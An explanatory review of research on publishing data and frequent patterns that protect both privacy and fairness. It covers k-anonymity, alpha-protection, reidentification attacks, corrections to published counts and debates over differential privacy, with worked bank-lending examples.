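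### Who can still check for bias

Hiding applicants' sex also prevents recipients from calculating slift to audit the bank's decisions, or those of a model trained on the table, unless they get that information from somewhere else. The publisher can still run such checks on the original data.

According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 widened the permission to use sensitive data about people, for instance on their health or ethnicity, where detecting and reducing bias strictly requires it. EU law calls such data "special categories". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the conditions in the new Article 4a for providers of high-risk systems. Synthetic or anonymized data must be inadequate for the task, and the provider must restrict re-use, keep the data secure and delete them once it has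 corrected the bias. According to DLA Piper, a provider has to meet all of the safeguards. Article 4a also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems. When the amendment was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict necessity test, the National Law Review reported.

A table that hides race makes the first condition easier to meet, because a provider can't use it to look for racial bias. But Article 4a only permits processing and doesn't oblige a bank to hand over its original records. A provider who must restrict re-use of those records and delete them could hardly publish them. Sex is not one of the special categories, so an auditor looking for bias against women would rely on the EU's ordinary data protection rules instead.

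### Experiments on census data

Domingo-Ferrer and his co-authors tested their algorithm on the training part of the Adult census data, with eight columns as the quasi-identifier: education, marital status, native country, occupation, race, relationship, sex and type of employer. They set the minimum support at 5% and varied k, alpha, tau and the measure. The protected attributes were race and sex, race and marital status, or all three.

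Both algorithms ran faster as k increased. Alpha-protective Incognito was slower than plain Incognito only when tau was six or eight. At lower values of tau it was faster, because the discrimination test discarded many versions early, which saved more time than the test took. Using elift instead of slift gave a small further speedup because of the generalization property.

The speed comparison is less favourable than it sounds because many of the runs used tau = 4, and only tau = 8 covers every rule in the definition of alpha-protection. With tau = 4, a table can pass even though it contains frequent discriminatory rules with five or more conditions. The full guarantee requires the slower search at tau = 8.

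Hajian compares the quality of the resulting tables in four ways:

- Generalization height is the number of steps up the lattice.
- The discernibility ratio adds up the squared sizes of the groups of identical records and divides the sum by the square of the total number of records. It is 1 if all records look the same.
- The classification metric penalizes each record whose outcome differs from that of the majority in its group.
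- Classification accuracy is the share of correct predictions on separate test data by J48, a standard decision-tree program trained on the anonymized table.

On all four measures, tables that were both anonymous and alpha-protective were as good as tables that were only anonymous, or slightly worse. The differences appeared when k was large and there were more protected attributes, and for the first two measures also when alpha was low. The 2014 paper, which adds other classifiers and rule-learning methods, likewise concludes that the extra loss is small or nil.

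The ten-record table helps explain why protection against discrimination can seem to reduce data quality so little. Showing sex and hiding race takes two steps up the lattice and has a discernibility ratio of 0.52. Hiding sex and showing race in two groups also takes two steps and has a ratio of 0.50. By these measures, the protected version loses no more quality than the other, although it lacks the column an auditor needs. The classification metric penalizes two records in the first version and four in the second. Sex was a good predictor of this bank's decisions because the bank treated women worse, so part of the measured loss of quality is the intended effect of protection.

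None of the four measures shows whether a model trained on the protected table treats men and women more equally, which is the goal. Arcolezi and colleagues later measured such differences in treatment for ordinary anonymization, but not for tables that had also passed a test for alpha-protection.

### Attacks on generalized tables

The method also depends on k-anonymity to protect the people in the table. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) presents the strongest recent challenge to k-anonymity. It introduced "downcoding", a way of undoing generalization that works because publishers try not to generalize data more than they must.

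Cohen gives an example with four people, two of whom are old. One of the old people is rich, and the other two people are neither old nor rich. To make the table 2-anonymous, the publisher hides only the wealth of the two old people. A reader can work out that exactly one of them is rich, because if both or neither were rich, their records would already have matched and the publisher would have had no reason to hide anything.

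Cohen proves that for some kinds of data and some hierarchies, an attacker can recover much of the hidden detail from the output of any method that generalizes no record more than necessary. The attack works even if every column belongs to the quasi-identifier, so it also defeats l-diversity and t-closeness. The attacker must know the statistical distribution of the data. In a separate attack, Cohen used LinkedIn to reidentify three students in a k-anonymous dataset about Harvard and MIT online courses, and showed that thousands more might be vulnerable.

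Domingo-Ferrer had defended anonymization against critics before. *Supplementary Materials for How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2015) supported a comment in *Science* on a study of how easily people can be reidentified from credit card records. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) replied to Cohen in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, arguing that downcoding works only against minimum generalization, which is "very rarely used" because it is hard to compute. Publishers normally use approximate methods that coarsen the data more than necessary, and they often delete records as well. Nobody can reverse these changes.

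This defence fits the 2014 method badly, because alpha-protective Incognito is an exact algorithm and the 2014 paper recommends choosing the version of the table that loses the least information. Cohen also points out that his proof needs only a weak, local kind of minimality, which is practical to compute, although he knew of no free software that guaranteed it.

The 2014 method is protected from Cohen's proof by its use of full-domain generalization. Cohen assumes local recoding, in which a publisher can coarsen some records more than others. With full-domain generalization, the publisher in his example would have to hide everyone's wealth. The reader would learn only that the two old people differ in wealth, or the other two do, or both. That inference is much weaker, but it still reveals something. The discrimination test may also leak information. If a publisher hides sex in a table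 so large that privacy clearly didn't require hiding it, a reader who knows the method can guess that the original data failed the discrimination test.

An attack published shortly before the reply makes approximate methods look less safe than Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez suggest. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data* (Chhillar, Sutter and colleagues, 2025) examines local recoding in ARX, a free program popular in health research. ARX repeatedly picks the best generalization for the records that remain. If it didn't use a finer grouping, that grouping must have contained too few records. An attacker can turn many such clues into equations and list the solutions. On data from community clinics and a US hospital database, the attack shrank the set of possible original records by an average factor of between 7 and 39,000 in the groups where it worked. It needs no outside information,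 not even the distribution that Cohen's attacker has to know. Narrowing the possibilities doesn't by itself identify a patient, and the attack doesn't apply to full-domain generalization. ARX's developers added a warning about local recoding to their documentation in August 2025.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez accept that the usual definition of k-anonymity permits vulnerable methods. They recommend probabilistic k-anonymity instead, which requires that an intruder who knows the method, whatever outside data set they have, can link a record to the right person with a probability of at most 1/k. Publishers must still prove that their own method meets this requirement. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez suggest forming groups of at least k similar records and shuffling the quasi-identifier values within each group. This preserves the totals in every column, but it attaches some people's attributes to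 other people's records. Hajian and her co-authors chose generalization to avoid false data.

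## Publishing patterns that neither identify people nor discriminate

A bank can share the patterns in its records without releasing the records. It publishes its frequent patterns, meaning combinations of values that occur in at least a chosen number of records, along with each pattern's support, the number of records that contain it. Hajian, Domingo-Ferrer and their co-authors in Pisa developed a method that changes these published counts and leaves the records unchanged, which they call pattern sanitization. *Fair pattern discovery* (Hajian, Monreale and colleagues, 2014) deals with discrimination in published patterns, and the thesis and the 2015 journal paper combine this with privacy.

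### How large counts expose small groups

The privacy half of the method comes from *Anonymity Preserving Pattern Discovery*, an earlier paper by Atzori, Bonchi and colleagues, including Giannotti and Pedreschi. It argues that patterns covering many people can still expose individuals. Its example uses 30,162 records from the Adult census data and keeps only patterns that cover at least 18,100 people. A reader can still work out from the counts that exactly 36 people had a native country other than the United States, reported a capital loss and did not work in the private sector.

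The reader does this by adding and subtracting. With the veterinarians who got credit, one subtraction was enough: 41 − 40 = 1. With two extra attributes it takes a little more work. If a release covers 60 veterinarians, of whom 50 have high incomes, 45 own homes and 38 do both, then 60 − 50 − 45 + 38 = 3 do neither. In general, let I be a set of values and J the same set with further values added. The number of records that contain all of I and none of the added values is

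$$f_I^J = \sum_{I \subseteq X \subseteq J} (-1)^{|X \setminus I|}\, \mathrm{supp}(X).$$

If this number is above zero but below k, the published counts in the sum form an inference channel. To block it, the publisher adds k to the support of I and of every subset of I. With k = 8, the 41 veterinarians become 49, and the subtraction gives nine. The publisher also adds eight to the number of veterinarians, the number of approved applicants and the total number of records, to keep the counts consistent. Adding only the missing seven would be enough to reach k, but it could open new channels. It would also leave many differences at exactly k, so a reader could work out k and where the publisher had made changes.

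This protection is weaker than k-anonymity in a table, where k real records share the same values. The only obstacle for a reader who knows the method is not knowing whether a count of nine means nine people or one person and eight additions. The guarantee also doesn't cover channels that involve unpublished patterns. In an example by Atzori and colleagues with k = 3, a reader can work out from the published counts that an unpublished one is exactly three, and use it to isolate a group of two. They considered such attacks difficult and left them for later work.

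### Correcting a refusal rate

The discrimination half also works by adding to counts. Slift for the female veterinarians is 1.45, because the bank refused 20 of the 34 women and 19 of the 47 men. To bring it below 1.25, the method leaves the refusals as they are and adds Δ to the number of female veterinarians:

$$\frac{20/(34+\Delta)}{19/47} < 1.25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta > \frac{20 \times 47}{19 \times 1.25} - 34 \approx 5.58.$$

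Rounded up, Δ is 6. The release now shows 20 refusals among 40 women, and slift is 1.24.

In effect, the bank has invented six female veterinarians who applied for credit and never got a decision. If the minimum support is low enough for the release to include the 14 women whom the bank approved, a reader can add them to the 20 it denied, get 34, and undo the correction. A reader who compares approval rates will think the bank treated women worse than it did, because the women's rate appears to be 14 out of 40 instead of 14 out of 34, and its ratio to the men's rate falls from 0.69 to 0.59.

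Elift needs a different correction, because adding women would also lower the denial rate for all veterinarians. The method instead adds refused applicants of unknown sex. At alpha = 1.2, two are enough, reducing elift from 1.22 to 1.19. The women's figures stay the same, while the denial rate for everyone else rises in the data.

Atzori and colleagues admitted that "the transactions virtually added are fake" and thought removing records would often be more reasonable, although it distorts the counts more. Hajian and her co-authors chose to add records, which keeps every frequent pattern in the release. This is hard to reconcile with their work on tables, where they avoided false values. The altered counts may be good enough for a bank that gives lending rules to its staff, since they weaken the rule against women. But they mislead anyone who wants to know how the bank behaved, so a publisher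 should at least disclose the changes.

The thesis also claims that these corrections never create new discrimination, but the proof does not cover groups defined by two protected attributes. Suppose 14 of the 34 women are young and the bank refused eight of those 14. Compared with all other veterinarians, young women have a slift of 1.24, which passes. The correction for women adds six to the total number of veterinarians but none to the number of young women. The denial rate of everyone else therefore appears to fall, and slift for young women rises to 1.35. Testing the patterns again after the corrections would reveal this, but the algorithm in the thesis tests them only once.

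### Why privacy comes first

Blocking an inference channel can change discrimination in either direction. Hajian gives two examples with k = 8:

| | Women refused | Men refused | Group exposed | Count raised | slift before | slift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 32 of 45 | 16 of 58 | 3 low-paid women | Women, to 53 | 2.58 | 2.19 |
| Example 2 | 23 of 45 | 26 of 58 | 2 low-paid men | Men, to 66 | 1.14 | 1.30 |

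In the second example, protecting two men pushes the release past the threshold of 1.25. A publisher who corrects discrimination and then protects privacy could therefore undo the correction.

Hajian proves that correcting discrimination in a k-anonymous set of patterns can't undo the anonymity. Adding Δ to a pattern and all its subsets has the same effect as adding Δ identical records, and extra records can't make any group smaller. The algorithm therefore blocks the channels first, then looks for discriminatory patterns in the result and corrects those. It starts with the patterns that contain the most other discriminatory patterns, because one correction may then fix several.

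The proof has a gap, because a k-anonymous release may also contain groups of size zero. If all 34 female veterinarians earn more than €15,000, raising the number of female veterinarians to 40 creates an apparent group of six who earn less. Six is below k, so this is a new inference channel by the thesis's definition. The group contains no real people, and the theorem's practical point still holds, but a reader might mistake one of the six for somebody they know. Adding at least k whenever a correction is necessary would close the gap but increase distortion.

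### When a legitimate reason explains the difference

Some differences between groups have a lawful explanation, though lawyers must decide which reasons count. Hajian applies employment law's idea of a genuine occupational requirement to credit. If most of the women in a group paid earlier loans late, and the bank generally refuses late payers, the bank might not be discriminating by sex.

A reason explains a discriminatory pattern if it passes two tests, with a strictness d between 0 and 1:

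1. The denial rate among people to whom the reason applies is at least d times the denial rate of the protected group.
2. The reason applies to at least a share d of the protected group.

In the example, 64 veterinarians had paid late and the bank refused 37 of them, or 57.8%. With d = 0.9, the first test requires 52.9%. Of the 34 women, 31 had paid late, or 91.2%, so the second test is met as well and the publisher can leave the pattern uncorrected. (The thesis at first gives 52 refusals among late payers, which is impossible because the bank refused only 39 veterinarians, and later uses 37.)

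These tests never compare late-paying women with late-paying men, so clear discrimination can pass as justified. Imagine 90 women and 10 men who all paid late. The bank refused 54 of the women and one of the men, so women were six times as likely to be refused. Late payment can't explain the difference, because everyone paid late. Yet both tests are met, because the bank refused 55% of late payers, which is more than 0.9 times the women's 60%, and every woman paid late. The two rates are close because most of the late payers are women.

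Privacy protection can also remove an explanation. If 59 of the 64 late payers earn more than €15,000, the publisher must hide the remaining five by raising the published count of late payers from 64 to 72. The denial rate among late payers then drops to 51.4%, and the explanation fails the first test.

### Experiments on two data sets

Hajian tested the method on the training part of the Adult dataset and on the German credit dataset, which covers 1,000 bank customers rated as good or bad credit risks. The protected groups were women and people aged 30 or under in Adult, and older people and foreign workers in German credit.

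With a minimum support of 10%, k = 5 and alpha = 1.2, the combined method changed the support of 42.1% of the patterns from the Adult data set, compared with 39.48% for privacy protection alone. The average change in support was 1.04%, compared with 0.15%. Hajian calls the extra distortion marginal. That is fair for the number of patterns affected, but the average change, though still small, was about seven times as large.

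She also used the patterns to predict incomes and credit ratings for new records. When the patterns that match a record disagree, the classifier follows the group of patterns with the strongest statistical link to its outcome. The table shows the share of correct predictions, again with slift and a minimum support of 10%:

| Data | k | alpha | Original patterns | Privacy only | Non-discrimination only | Both |
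|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 | 1.2 | 74.4% | 76.3% | 69.1% | 72.4% |
| Adult | 5 | 1.5 | 74.4% | 76.3% | 73.9% | 75.2% |
| Adult | 50 | 1.2 | 74.4% | 75.1% | 69.1% | 68.2% |
| Adult | 50 | 1.5 | 74.4% | 75.1% | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| German | 3 | 1.2 | 70.0% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 58.2% |
| German | 3 | 1.8 | 70.0% | 64.5% | 61.5% | 62.4% |
| German | 10 | 1.2 | 70.0% | 58.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
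| German | 10 | 1.8 | 70.0% | 58.3% | 61.5% | 60.5% |

Hajian sees no significant difference between the combined method and either protection alone. The combined method does about as well as non-discrimination alone, or better. Compared with privacy alone, it loses two to seven percentage points of accuracy at alpha = 1.2, which a lender would notice. It loses about one or two points at the more lenient thresholds, and in the last row accuracy improves.

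The larger problem is that these classifiers were hardly worth preserving. About 76% of the people in Adult have low incomes, and 70% of the German customers are good risks. A program that always predicted the more common outcome would be more accurate than the original Adult patterns, as accurate as the original German ones, and more accurate than every protected German version. A lender may accept more mistakes to catch more bad risks, but Hajian doesn't report how many bad risks each version caught. The experiment therefore can't show that the protected patterns remain useful for decisions.

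Privacy protection affected discrimination differently in the two data sets. In Adult, it removed no discriminatory patterns and sometimes created them. With a minimum support of 15%, alpha = 1.3 and k = 100, a third of the discriminatory patterns in the anonymized set were new. The Adult percentages are probably based on only a few patterns, because most are simple fractions like a quarter or a third. In German credit, protection created no discriminatory patterns and removed many. With the same minimum support and alpha = 1.2, it removed 9.8% of them at k = 5 and 82.35% at k = 15. Adding 15 to a count has a much larger effect in German credit, which has 1,000 records, than in Adult, which has 32,561. The removed patterns no longer counted as discriminatory because the publisher had added imaginary applicants to the data. The bank's treatment of the real applicants had not changed.

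Hajian also measured the share of discriminatory patterns that had an explanation, treating any non-protected attribute as a legitimate reason. At d = 0.85, the share was 70% in Adult and about 62% in German credit; at d = 0.95, it was zero in both. Making the German credit patterns k-anonymous reduced the share from about 62% to 2%, even with k = 3. A publisher who accepts explained patterns may therefore find that most of them no longer have an explanation after anonymization.

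### Using differential privacy instead

Domingo-Ferrer and his coauthors also combined their corrections with differential privacy. They used the algorithm from *PrivBasis* (Li, Qardaji and colleagues, 2012), which publishes the K most frequent patterns with noisy counts. An earlier method chose K patterns directly from all possible ones, but there are so many rare patterns that some are chosen by chance, and the results become poor when K is large.

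PrivBasis first narrows the search by estimating how many different values appear in the top K patterns and selecting that many frequent values, along with the most frequent pairs among them. It makes these choices partly at random, so that no one person's record has much influence. It then builds a few small sets, called bases, from these values and pairs so that every frequent pattern should fit inside one of them.

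The algorithm then counts records. A basis with the three values female, veterinarian and refused divides all records into eight bins, one for each combination of having or lacking these values. Each person belongs to only one bin per basis, so with w bases, adding random noise of scale w/ε to every bin's count is enough for ε-differential privacy. To get the number of female veterinarians, the algorithm adds the counts of the two bins that contain them, one for refused applicants and one for the rest. Each step uses part of the total ε.

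Noise can make a bin's count negative, so a pattern may appear rarer than a narrower pattern it includes. Hajian and her co-authors replace negative counts with zero to prevent this. They then test the noisy counts for discrimination and correct them as before. Because these steps don't use the original records, they can't weaken the privacy guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the publisher fixes K in advance. The thesis suggests calculating K from a minimum support, but doing so on the exact data uses information that the privacy calculation doesn't account for.

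The noise matters less in larger data sets. If there are three bases of eight values each and the publisher uses ε = 1 for the counts, the count for a pattern of two values is the sum of 64 noisy bins, with a typical error of about 34. That is 1% of the 3,256 people needed for a support of 10% in Adult, but a third of the 100 needed in German credit. Replacing negative counts with zero makes the error worse, because it adds about 1.5 to the count of each empty bin on average.

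The thesis reports only preliminary comparisons and calls for more experiments. In the journal version, Hajian and colleagues conclude that their methods based on k-anonymity give a better trade-off between protection and data quality than those based on differential privacy. The k-anonymous version has part of this advantage by design, because it keeps exactly the original set of frequent patterns, while PrivBasis can lose some and introduce false ones. But k and ε measure different things, so no experiment can set them to equal levels of protection. Unlike the k-anonymous version, differential privacy also protects against a reader who knows the method or combines unpublished counts.

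### The dispute over differential privacy

Domingo-Ferrer later became a prominent critic of how companies and researchers use differential privacy. In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020) accept it as a neat definition that suits statistical queries such as averages, but object to using it to release individual records, collect data continuously or train models. These uses need so much noise that the results are often poor, and practitioners respond by choosing a large ε. The recommended maximum for meaningful protection is about 1, but Apple reportedly used 6 on desktops and 14 in one version of its phone software. With ε = 14, one person's data may change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 1.2 million.

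Repeated use makes this worse because the values of ε add up. Apple reportedly added them only within a single day, and Google only for answers that had not changed. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues call both practices severely flawed because the data still concern the same person. They also criticize relaxed definitions that tolerate a small probability δ of failure. If δ is around one divided by the number of records, a method can meet the definition while publishing a few people's complete records.

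For machine learning, they cite a 2016 experiment in which an image classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 73% at ε = 8 and to 67% at ε = 2. These figures may not hold for current methods.

This criticism applies only partly to published patterns. Pattern counts are statistics about groups, and the critics think mild noise may be enough for that kind of output. The calculation for Adult supports this. Their point about repeated releases applies to a bank that publishes new patterns every year about many of the same customers. But k-anonymity has the same problem, and it doesn't give the publisher a running total of the privacy loss. Atzori and colleagues note that a reader can break the protection by comparing several sets of patterns extracted from the same data with different minimum supports. They advise publishers to anonymize the largest set once and take the others from it, which doesn't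 help when the data change.

Clifton and Tassa's *On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy*, which the 2020 critics cite, concludes that both approaches have their place. For the patterns in this section, the choice depends mainly on the number of records. A publisher with tens of thousands can add the noise that differential privacy requires and still have useful patterns, with a guarantee that doesn't depend on what readers know. With 1,000 records, the noise may swamp the patterns, but k-anonymity also distorted the German data badly, so a small lender may do better to publish fewer patterns.
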